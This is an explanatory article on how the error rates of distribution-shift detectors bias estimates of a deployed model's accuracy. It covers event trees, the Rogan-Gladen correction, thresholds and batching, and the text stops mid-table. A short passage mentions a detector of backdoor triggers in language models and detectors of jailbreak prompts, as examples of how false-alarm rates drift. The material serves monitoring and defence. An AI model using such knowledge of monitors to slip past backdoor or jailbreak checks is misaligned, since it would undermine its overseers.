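# How imperfect distribution-shift detectors bias estimates of a deployed model's accuracy and risk

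## Why shift detectors are used to estimate deployed accuracy

The accuracy of a machine-learning model is the share of its outputs that are correct. Developers usually measure it before release on held-out data, which are labelled examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. The result is a fair guide to later performance only if the model keeps receiving the same kind of input, and often it does not. Hospitals buy new scanners, customers change their habits, and a camera set up in summer has to work in snow. Distribution shift is any such difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

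A shift detector is a program that flags an input, or a batch of inputs, as unlike the training data. An operator can count these flags to estimate how often shift occurs, and use that to estimate the model's current accuracy without labelling any of its outputs. But the detector also makes errors, and they affect the estimate.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, measured how much the accuracy of image classifiers falls in new settings. One of the collections they used, NICO++, holds about 230,000 photographs in 60 classes, sorted by context. A classifier trained on a single context had an accuracy of 0.93 on held-out images from that context, but only 0.24 to 0.27 in five other contexts, including autumn, grass and water. A second classifier,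 trained on camera-trap pictures, scored 0.87 on held-out pictures and 0.31 on shifted ones. Using the held-out figures for the new settings would have overstated accuracy by at least 0.56.

Much of the loss in accuracy comes from shortcuts. A network learns whatever features predict the label in its training data, even if they are unrelated to what it should recognise. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific watermarks and a skin-cancer classifier that relied on markings on the patient's skin. Held-out images contain the same watermarks and markings, so relying on them also raises accuracy on a held-out test.

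Engineers can measure a deployed model's accuracy by comparing its recent outputs with the true outcomes, but those outcomes often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three commercial examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a borrower defaults months after the lending decision. Engineers therefore watch the input data, where they can see changes at once. However, the size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect, so an alarm alone does not show how accurate the model is. Leest and colleagues note that a failed database join that blanks out a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in refreshing another feature may do a great deal.

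Some methods estimate accuracy directly, without a detector. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes one family, which averages the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its chosen class) over the unlabelled inputs and uses the result as the estimated accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so practitioners first calibrate them by rescaling the probabilities until the average matches the true accuracy on labelled validation data. Li and colleagues calibrate each class separately and cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. But the rescaling relies on data from before the shift, and according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), confidence no longer tracks accuracy reliably under shift.

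Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble current inputs, then computes performance on the weighted set. Leest and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. The estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was off by 0.01 on average when customer behaviour had changed. When a simulated pipeline fault had overwritten half of the activity records with zeros, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for an estimate that assumed nothing had changed.

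Detector-based estimation makes a cruder assumption than either. It assumes that inputs fall into two kinds, ordinary and shifted, and that the model has a stable accuracy on each, which developers can measure in advance.

### How a detector works and how to score it

Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and inputs that the training data does not adequately cover are out-of-distribution (OOD), so shift detectors are also called OOD detectors. Most compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

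The softmax function turns a network's raw outputs into class probabilities, and a softmax-confidence detector flags an input when the highest of these probabilities is low. A nearest-neighbour detector flags an input when its internal features in the network are far from those of the closest training examples.

Confidence can be useful for detecting shift even when it is an unreliable measure of accuracy, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average, which is absurd as an estimate of accuracy because noise has no correct digit. Yet a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen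 noise image about 90% of the time.

The nearest-neighbour version comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). It sets the threshold using only in-distribution data, typically so that about 95% of that data passes without an alarm. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, but not the share of shifted inputs the detector will catch, which depends on how far the shift moves them from the training data.

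Scoring a detector requires calibration data, which are labelled examples of both kinds of input collected before deployment. Suppose a developer runs a detector on 1,000 examples of each kind and gets these counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted inputs | 800 | 200 |
| In-distribution inputs | 100 | 900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of shifted inputs that the detector flags, here 0.8. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that it does not flag, here 0.9, which makes the false-alarm rate 0.1. Sun and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as the positives, so their "true positive rate" of 95% is a TNR of 0.95 under these definitions. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, here 0.85, and random guessing gives 0.5.

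Youden's J, which equals TPR + TNR − 1, gives the same information on a more convenient scale. Youden proposed it for medical tests in 1950. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that J is 1 for a test that never errs and 0 for a test that provides no information. The detector in the table flags 10% of inputs when none are shifted and 80% when all are, so its J is 0.7. This difference is the most the alarm rate can change in response to shift.

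The accuracy of real detectors varies a good deal from task to task. In tests by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the softmax detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on NICO++ and 0.69 on the camera traps, while the nearest-neighbour detector had 0.70 and 0.89.

### From alarms to an accuracy estimate

Write p for the shift rate, the true share of deployed inputs that are shifted. Write a_in for the model's accuracy on in-distribution inputs and a_out for its accuracy on shifted ones. Overall accuracy is then the average of these two conditional accuracies, each weighted by how often its kind of input turns up:

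accuracy = (1 − p) · a_in + p · a_out

If D is the accuracy gap, a_in − a_out, the same equation becomes accuracy = a_in − p · D. Held-out testing is equivalent to setting p to zero.

The running example is a model with an accuracy of 0.93 on ordinary inputs and 0.25 on shifted ones, close to the NICO++ results. It runs alongside the detector in the table, which has a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9. All calculations for this example are illustrative, not findings from any study. The accuracy gap is 0.68, so if a fifth of inputs are shifted, the model's overall accuracy is 0.93 − 0.2 × 0.68, or 0.794. If half are shifted, it is 0.59.

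Developers can measure a_in before deployment on held-out data. They can also measure a_out if they have labelled examples of shifted inputs. If they don't, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest making some artificially, for instance by adding noise to ordinary images. Developers can measure the detector's TPR and TNR on the same calibration data. But the shift rate depends on where and when the model is used and can change from week to week, so no test before release can reveal it. The operator has to infer it from the detector's alarms.

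The alarm rate, the share of deployed inputs that the detector flags, is a biased estimate of the shift rate. In the running example, 200 of 1,000 inputs are shifted. The detector catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, for a total of 240 alarms. An operator who used the alarm rate of 0.24 as the shift rate would estimate the model's accuracy at 0.767 instead of the true 0.794. A standard correction recovers the true shift rate of 0.2 if the assumed TPR and TNR are right and sampling noise has not distorted the counts.

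Even with that correction, error can enter in four places:

1. The detector's error rates. Developers measure TPR and TNR on whatever shifted data they have, and a detector that catches 80% of one kind of shift may catch far fewer of another.
2. The shift rate. The alarm rate comes from a window, a limited run of recent verdicts, so it fluctuates by chance. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies the fluctuation.
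3. The conditional accuracies. On a task of outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, the model that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 0.74 on one unfamiliar collection and 0.33 on another. No single value of a_out fits both.
4. The link between the detector's errors and the model's. The shifted inputs that a detector misses may be easier or harder for the model than the ones it catches. With a softmax detector there is an obvious way for this to happen, since an input on which the model is confidently wrong is also one that raises no alarm. Overall accuracy, given the right p, a_in and a_out, does not depend on the link. The accuracy of the outputs that people go on to use because no alarm sounded does.

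### Where the method comes from

The method of splitting outcomes by successive events and multiplying the probabilities comes from nuclear engineering. In the early 1970s, US officials wanted to know the probability of a reactor meltdown, which had never happened and so couldn't be estimated from past accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, calculated it from the probabilities of smaller events. One of the study's appendices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), describes the tool, a modified form of the decision trees then used in business. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. Each path through the tree has a probability and a consequence.

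The study also used fault trees, a related technique for working out how combinations of equipment failures cause an accident. NASA and aircraft manufacturers had already developed the technique. The study was harshly received. According to Thomas Wellock's short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *The Reactor Safety Study*, outside reviewers praised the methodology but attacked some of the calculations and an executive summary that ignored the uncertainty in the probabilities. The approach, known as probabilistic risk assessment, regained its standing after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Small coolant losses and operator error contributed to that accident, as the study had foreseen. The reviewers' complaint about uncertainty also applies to an event tree for a deployed model, because its probabilities are estimates too.

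Nobody can directly observe whether an input is shifted, but epidemiology offers a useful precedent for this problem. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to infer how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive, given the test's error rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test gives a false positive for about 3% of uninfected people, which would produce about seven positives in a group of that size even if nobody were infected. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but this estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-positive rate was based on only 32 uninfected people.

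For a deployed model, inputs take the place of patients and the shift detector takes the place of the test. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, suggested that a log of monitor verdicts could supply the probabilities for a risk assessment. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026) developed this suggestion into an event tree in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*. The tree branches first on whether an input is shifted, with a probability that comes from the corrected alarm rate, and then on whether the model gets the input right. Adding the probabilities of the two paths that end in a correct output gives the accuracy equation above, and assigning a cost to each end point turns the same tree into an estimate of risk. In simulated deployments on five datasets, the accuracy estimates were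 typically off by between 0.01 and 0.1.

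## Defining the shift and measuring the detector's error rates

The event tree first separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones, so a developer has to decide what counts as shifted before measuring a detector's error rates. The developer then chooses calibration data to represent the shift, sets a threshold, and decides whether the detector classifies inputs one at a time or in batches. All of these choices affect the TPR and TNR.

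### What counts as a shifted input

Researchers disagree about what a shift detector should flag. The narrowest definition counts an input as out-of-distribution only if its class was absent from the training data, such as a giraffe shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detectors for image classifiers, follows this definition and treats a familiar object in odd lighting or an unfamiliar style as in-distribution, because the classifier should still recognise it. The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes such images among its in-distribution images, so an alarm on any of them is an error.

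A broader definition also counts changed conditions as shift. A third definition, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*, counts an input as out-of-distribution if the model gets it wrong, whatever the reason.

Suppose the classifier in the running example receives 1,000 photographs. Of these, 800 are ordinary, 160 show known objects in changed conditions, and 40 show new objects, for which the classifier has no label. It correctly classifies 744 of the ordinary photographs, 40 of those in changed conditions, and none of those showing new objects.

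| What counts as shifted | Shift rate | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0 |
| New classes and changed conditions | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Any input the model gets wrong | 0.216 | 1 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is 0.784 in every row, but the method needs conditional accuracies that developers can measure in advance and that stay the same in use. If only new classes count as a shift, the in-distribution accuracy of 0.82 is a weighted average of 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 0.25 under changed conditions, so it falls whenever changed conditions become more common. A developer who measured it on ordinary held-out photographs would get 0.93. If a shift is defined as a model failure, both accuracies are constants, and the only difficulty left is building a detector that recognises the model's mistakes directly.

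Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues define a shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in use. They call a single input out-of-distribution if the training distribution gives it a probability close to zero. In their experiments, they use a simpler rule and count every image from outside the training context as shifted, however familiar it looks. Some of these shifts reduce accuracy much less than others. On OfficeHome, a collection of images of household and office objects in several styles, their classifier's accuracy was 0.39 on held-out images, 0.30 on product pictures and 0.11 on clip art.

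A developer might prefer to ignore shifts that do no harm. Standard tests of whether two samples differ raise alarms over small differences that leave predictive performance intact. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2022) proposes an alarm only when the new sample as a whole is substantively worse than the old one, by a measure that the user chooses.

### A detector's TPR depends on the mix of shifts

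If the definition covers several kinds of shift, a detector has no single TPR. Let w₁ be the share of the first kind among all shifted inputs and TPR₁ the detector's TPR on that kind, and so on for the others. Then

TPR = w₁ · TPR₁ + w₂ · TPR₂ + …

In the running example, the detector flagged 800 of 1,000 shifted calibration inputs. Suppose that, of the 1,000, 800 were snow scenes and 200 were taken at dusk, and that the model is then deployed where those proportions are reversed.

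| | TPR | Calibration: inputs | Flagged | Deployment: inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 200 | 180 |
| Dusk | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 |
| All shifted inputs | | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 500 |

The detector is the same, but its TPR has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 and its J from 0.7 to 0.4. An operator who kept assuming a TPR of 0.8 would underestimate the shift rate. With two kinds of shift, the error in the assumed TPR is the change in the mix multiplied by the difference between the detector's TPRs for the two kinds, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

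If snow and dusk are the only shifts in deployment, the TPR must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. For a kind of shift that was missing from the calibration data, the TPR could be anything from 0 to 1. The TNR is also an average, taken over the kinds of ordinary input, so it changes when their mix changes.

Sampling error is small compared with the effect of a change in the mix. The standard error of a TPR measured on n independent shifted examples is √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n), and the same formula applies to the TNR. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the standard errors in the running example are 0.013 for the TPR, 0.009 for the TNR and 0.016 for J. With 100 of each, they are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05. The drop in TPR from 0.8 to 0.5 is more than 20 times the standard error from the larger set, so even a narrow confidence interval around a TPR does not account for a change in the mix. The formula also understates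 the sampling error if the examples are related, as when 1,000 frames come from ten cameras rather than 1,000.

An operator could recalculate the TPR for a new mix if they could tell from the alarms which kinds of shift were present, but most detectors reduce each input to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that several detectors gave to different kinds of shifted image. The detectors separated shifted images from ordinary ones well, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, and identifying the kind of shift from the score was much less accurate.

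Jaziri and colleagues also prove, under a mild condition, that for any single score there are different shifted distributions that produce exactly the same distribution of scores. They therefore replace the single score with a set of measurements taken at successive steps as a generative model removes noise from an image. These measurements allowed them to classify the type of shift as well as detect it.

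### Evidence that error rates do not carry over

Developers who lack real shifted data often make their own, but artificial shifts can be too easy to detect. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a monitor for a space launcher. Its developers made shifted recordings by rescaling ordinary ones and adding an offset and a steady trend. The detector identified these recordings correctly at every significance level. A developer with no other shifted data would estimate the TPR as 1 and would not know how well the detector handles subtler changes.

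Real data can mislead in the same way. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen shifted input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. *COOkeD* distinguishes near-OOD datasets, which contain new classes but look much like the training data, from far-OOD datasets, which also look different. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, cite a benchmark based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the best detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on the near datasets and 0.98 on the far ones.

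To separate the effect of new classes from that of changed conditions, Yang and colleagues hand-picked 31,807 photographs in 637 new classes from ImageNet's parent collection, keeping the style of photography the same. They then ran nine detectors on 13 networks. The softmax detector had an average AUROC of 0.80 on these photographs, and the nearest-neighbour detector had 0.59. The nearest-neighbour detector had reached 0.76 on an older test set, whose new classes came from a different source.

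The detectors were more sensitive to a change of style than to a change of class. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of familiar objects with photographs of objects from new classes, every detector tended to score the sketches as more unusual. The nearest-neighbour detector did so 74% of the time. Zooming in on a picture could also change its score greatly. Two newer detectors scored a picture of an ostrich as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class photographs. After the researchers zoomed in, that figure fell to just over 61%, although the classifier still identified the ostrich with 98% confidence.

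Such images cause false alarms for a developer who counts only new classes as shifted. If the developer also counts changed conditions, a TPR measured on sketches is likely to overstate the TPR on photographs of new objects.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors are flawed because those relying on a classifier measure whether an input produces unusual features or uncertain labels, rather than whether it comes from a different distribution. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs. The network hadn't needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 0.537. In networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful features improved the same detector by more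 than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one shifted dataset made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing the shift in advance.

Detection also depends on the strength of a shift. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) tested 13 detectors of interference with satellite-navigation signals. In simulations, the average AUROC fell by 0.002 when the interference weakened to 80% of its calibration strength, and by 0.064 at 20%. Trained detectors that combined five types of measurement lost less than half as much AUROC as simple physical ones. But stronger interference was not always easier to detect. In one set of field recordings, when Baweja calibrated detectors on the weakest fake signals and tested them on stronger ones, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.22.

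The evidence for the event-tree method is mixed. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* (2025), that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift does not necessarily suit another. When the group tested the event tree, they cross-validated the detectors' error rates by calibrating on some shifted contexts and checking the result on others.

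Errors in the estimated TNR were fairly low. Errors in the estimated TPR were consistently low only on NICO++ and the camera traps. They were high on OfficeHome at every batch size, moderate on the polyp images, and large for single images on Office31, which contains pictures of office objects from different cameras.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that they saw no detectors fail to generalise across types of shift on these benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the OfficeHome result. The test was also fairly easy, because each dataset supplied two to five shifted sets, all produced by the same broad kind of change. The low errors on NICO++ show that a detector calibrated on pictures with grass and rocks also works on pictures with water, but not how well it would work on pictures taken with a damaged lens.

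### Where to set the threshold

A more sensitive threshold raises the TPR and lowers the TNR. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems, points out that AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector runs at only one.

A detector can have an AUROC well above 0.5 and still have a small J at a particular threshold. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial images and tested six single-image detectors on another. With one of the classifiers, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a threshold that gave a true-positive rate of 95%, a common reference point in benchmarks, their false-positive rates were between 0.83 and 0.88, so J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was at most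 0.12.

The detector with an AUROC of 0.77 must have had a better threshold than the reference point, where J was 0.10. If the highest J at any threshold is M, the AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − M)²/2, so an AUROC of 0.77 requires a J of at least 0.32 at some threshold. Detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for counting shift, depending on where the developer sets the threshold.

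A developer needs shifted examples to find a threshold with a high J. In-distribution data is enough to set the false-alarm rate, but balancing false alarms against misses requires known out-of-distribution data, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains. The resulting threshold is the best one for the mix of shifts in the calibration data, and a different mix may require a different threshold.

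The false-alarm rate can also change when ordinary inputs change. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that alter a language model's behaviour. The detector monitors an acceptance rate that drops when a trigger is present. With no trigger, the rate averaged about 0.83 on mathematics problems and 0.68 on summaries of news articles. Inputs with a trigger averaged far lower in both settings, so the detector could still distinguish them, but a threshold chosen for the mathematics problems would raise too many false alarms on the summaries.

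*Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes a similar point about detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A threshold set on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false-alarm rate on messages from real users. If the rate is higher, an operator would see more alarms without any increase in jailbreaks.

### Comparing and choosing detectors

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compared the softmax and nearest-neighbour detectors with four others on five datasets. Entropy measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, and energy is computed from the network's outputs before the softmax step. GradNorm measures how steeply the entropy changes as the network's parameters change. Typicality uses the probability that a separate generative model assigns to the image. The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracies, with the best in each row in bold.

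| Dataset | Softmax | Nearest neighbour | Entropy | Energy | GradNorm | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Camera traps | 0.69 | **0.89** | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Office31 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | **0.89** |
| Polyps | – | **0.75** | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| OfficeHome | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | **0.61** | 0.52 |

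No detector does well on all five datasets. Typicality is close to chance on four of them and the best on the fifth. On OfficeHome, even the best detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.61, or a J of 0.22, so its alarm rate is just 22 percentage points higher on shifted data than on unshifted data. The researchers chose simple, popular detectors and acknowledge that better ones exist.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used the best detector for each dataset in their experiments with real detectors, which makes the method look better than it would in practice. The five winners have an average balanced accuracy of 0.81, but an operator who has to pick one detector before knowing the shift can't expect that much. Nearest neighbour, the best detector overall, averages 0.75 across the datasets, and all the entries in the table average 0.66. Picking a winner after seeing the scores also favours detectors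 that were lucky on that data. Developers can avoid this second problem by choosing the detector on one part of the calibration data and measuring its TPR and TNR on another.

Retraining the model can also change how detectors rank. Szyc and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed. The network's accuracy varied little (a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points). They used the ten versions to tell small photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC differed by 50 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and the detector could rank first or last among seven depending on the seed. A measured TPR therefore applies only to the trained network it was measured on, and developers have to measure it again after each update, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

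### One input or a batch

A detector can judge each input separately or give one verdict on a whole batch. Batch detectors usually test statistically whether the batch could have come from the same distribution as a reference sample. *Failing Loudly* (2019) got its best experimental results by passing the inputs through a pre-trained classifier and testing the simplified output.

Batches help because averaging reduces noise. Suppose scores are normally distributed, shifted images score one standard deviation higher than ordinary ones on average, and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. A single-image detector then has a TPR and a TNR of 0.69. Averaging 16 scores cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, so both rates rise to 0.98 with batches of 16 images that are either all shifted or all ordinary.

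Almansour and Tonguz found that detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 aerial images, but how much it improved depended on the test, the network and the target data. One test detected nearly all shifted windows at the smallest size, while another detected few until the windows were larger. These detection rates are TPRs, and an operator would also need the false-alarm rate on ordinary windows.

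According to *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which uses batches to detect adversarial inputs, the main benefit of a batch test is that it controls the false-alarm rate effectively. Its drawbacks are that it becomes unstable when batches are too small and that the system has to wait for a batch to fill.

Controlling false alarms depends on ordinary batches being representative of the training data. They often aren't, since a batch of images from one place or one hour covers only part of that data. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Framework for Distributional Shift Detection Under Sample-Bias*, found that batch tests tend to fail on such batches. They compared each batch with the most similar training examples instead of the whole training set, which typically raised balanced accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 and often eliminated false alarms.

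Mixed batches are a more serious problem for estimating the shift rate. Suppose every batch of 16 in the bell-curve example contains four shifted images. The average score then moves only a quarter of the way towards that of a fully shifted batch, and the detector flags 16% of batches. That percentage matches neither the share of images that are shifted (25%) nor the share of batches that contain any shifted images (100%).

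Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assume in their main experiments that each batch is entirely ordinary or entirely shifted, because shifts that matter in practice tend to come in clusters. That is plausible for video, but less so for a cloud service that pools requests from many users. When they mixed ordinary and shifted images within batches, the errors in estimated accuracy were much larger, and judging images one at a time beat nearly every larger batch size. They advise against batching if there is any doubt that batches are uniform.

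*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for methods that keep adjusting a model to the inputs it receives. Mixed batches strongly affected both accuracy and detection, but up to three fully shifted batches in a row did little harm.

Batching also changes what accuracy means. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues count a batch as correct if the model's accuracy on it is at least the 1st percentile of batch accuracies on in-distribution validation data. This threshold means about 99% of in-distribution batches count as correct, however accurate the model is.

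In the running example, a batch of 32 images would count as correct if the model got at least 26 of them right. If errors were independent, scoring by batch instead of by image would raise in-distribution accuracy from 0.93 to 0.99 and lower accuracy on shifted inputs from 0.25 to practically zero. Under a milder shift that left the model right on 75% of images, only 28% of batches would be correct. If half of all batches came from the original shift and the rest were in-distribution, 50% of batches would be correct, although the model would be right on 59% of images.

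## Estimating how often shift occurs from the alarm rate

Once a developer has measured a detector's TPR and TNR, an operator can estimate the shift rate from a log of recent verdicts. The calculation takes one line, but it magnifies both the noise in the log and any error in the measured TPR and TNR.

### How the alarm rate depends on the shift rate

Alarms come from two sources. A share p of the inputs are shifted, and the detector flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − p are ordinary, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction 1 − TNR of those. Adding the two gives the alarm rate, t:

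t = TPR · p + (1 − TNR) · (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives t = (1 − TNR) + J · p, a straight line that rises from the false-alarm rate at p = 0 to the TPR at p = 1. In the running example, t = 0.1 + 0.7p.

| True shift rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarm rate | Error if read as the shift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 | +0.07 |
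| 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The raw alarm rate is too high when shift is rare, because false alarms on the many ordinary inputs outnumber misses among the few shifted ones. When shift is common, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the alarm rate is too low. The two kinds of error cancel at

p* = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

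which is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Here that is 0.1 / 0.3, or 1/3. An operator whose true shift rate happened to be near a third would find the raw alarm rate accurate, and would be misled as soon as conditions changed.

The same bias affects any count made with an imperfect instrument. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. In simulations with such a judge, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy.

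False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured share. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected share, and as a rule of thumb starts correcting it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. By that rule, an operator using the detector in the running example should always correct the alarm rate, because the detector's false-alarm rate of 0.1 is at least a tenth of any possible alarm rate.

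### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Solving the alarm-rate equation for p gives the correction:

p̂ = (t − (1 − TNR)) / J

The hat marks an estimate. The formula subtracts the alarm rate expected with no shift, then divides the remainder by the detector's J. An alarm rate of 0.17 gives an estimate of 0.07 / 0.7 = 0.1, and a rate of 0.52 gives 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. Rogan and Gladen (1978) published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, whose abstract calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula Adjusted Count. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) lists several variants, including one that sets the threshold where J is highest and another that repeats the calculation at many thresholds and takes the median.

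The shares of flagged and unflagged inputs that are shifted depend on how common shift is, so shares measured on calibration data give a biased estimate when the deployed shift rate is different. In the running example's calibration set, 800 of the 900 flagged inputs were shifted (89%), as were 200 of the 1,100 unflagged ones (18%). Suppose the detector flags 240 of 1,000 deployed inputs, as it would at a true shift rate of 0.2. Applying the calibration shares gives 0.89 × 240 + 0.18 × 760, or about 350 shifted inputs, when there are actually 200. The estimate is too high because half of the calibration inputs were shifted, compared with a fifth of the deployed ones. In deployment, 67% of flagged inputs and 5% of unflagged ones are shifted.

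TPR and TNR don't have this problem, because each describes how the detector behaves on one kind of input, however common that kind is. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulation by varying the true rate in the calibration data from 0.25 to 0.75 while holding it at 0.5 in the test data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while three other estimators that use calibration data did not. Their simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, though. The correction still works when the amount of shift changes, but it fails if a change in the kind of shift alters the TPR.

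### Why a weak detector gives a noisy estimate

If the verdicts are independent, an alarm rate based on n of them has a standard error of √(t(1 − t)/n). The correction divides the alarm rate by J, so it divides the noise by J as well. An operator who knows the TPR and TNR exactly therefore gets an estimate with variance

Var(p̂) = t(1 − t) / (n · J²)

Developers usually have to estimate both rates. If they use m₁ shifted and m₀ ordinary calibration examples, the variance becomes

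Var(p̂) = [ t(1 − t)/n + p̂² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p̂)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ ] / J²

Edwards and colleagues give both formulas, which come from the 1978 paper. In the running example, with a shift rate of 0.2 and a window of 1,000 verdicts, the standard error is 0.019 if the error rates are known, 0.022 if they are estimated from 1,000 examples of each kind, and 0.041 if they are estimated from 100 of each. A longer window reduces only the first term, so with 100 calibration examples of each kind, the standard error can't fall below 0.036 however many verdicts the operator collects.

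J appears squared in the variance, so differences between detectors have large effects. The best detectors that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested had J values of 0.80 on NICO++ and 0.22 on OfficeHome. J doesn't determine the TPR and TNR separately, so the following example assumes they are equal and known. The true shift rate in the example is 0.2.

| | NICO++ detector | OfficeHome detector |
|---|---|---|
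| J | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Alarm rate | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Standard error, 1,000 verdicts | 0.017 | 0.071 |
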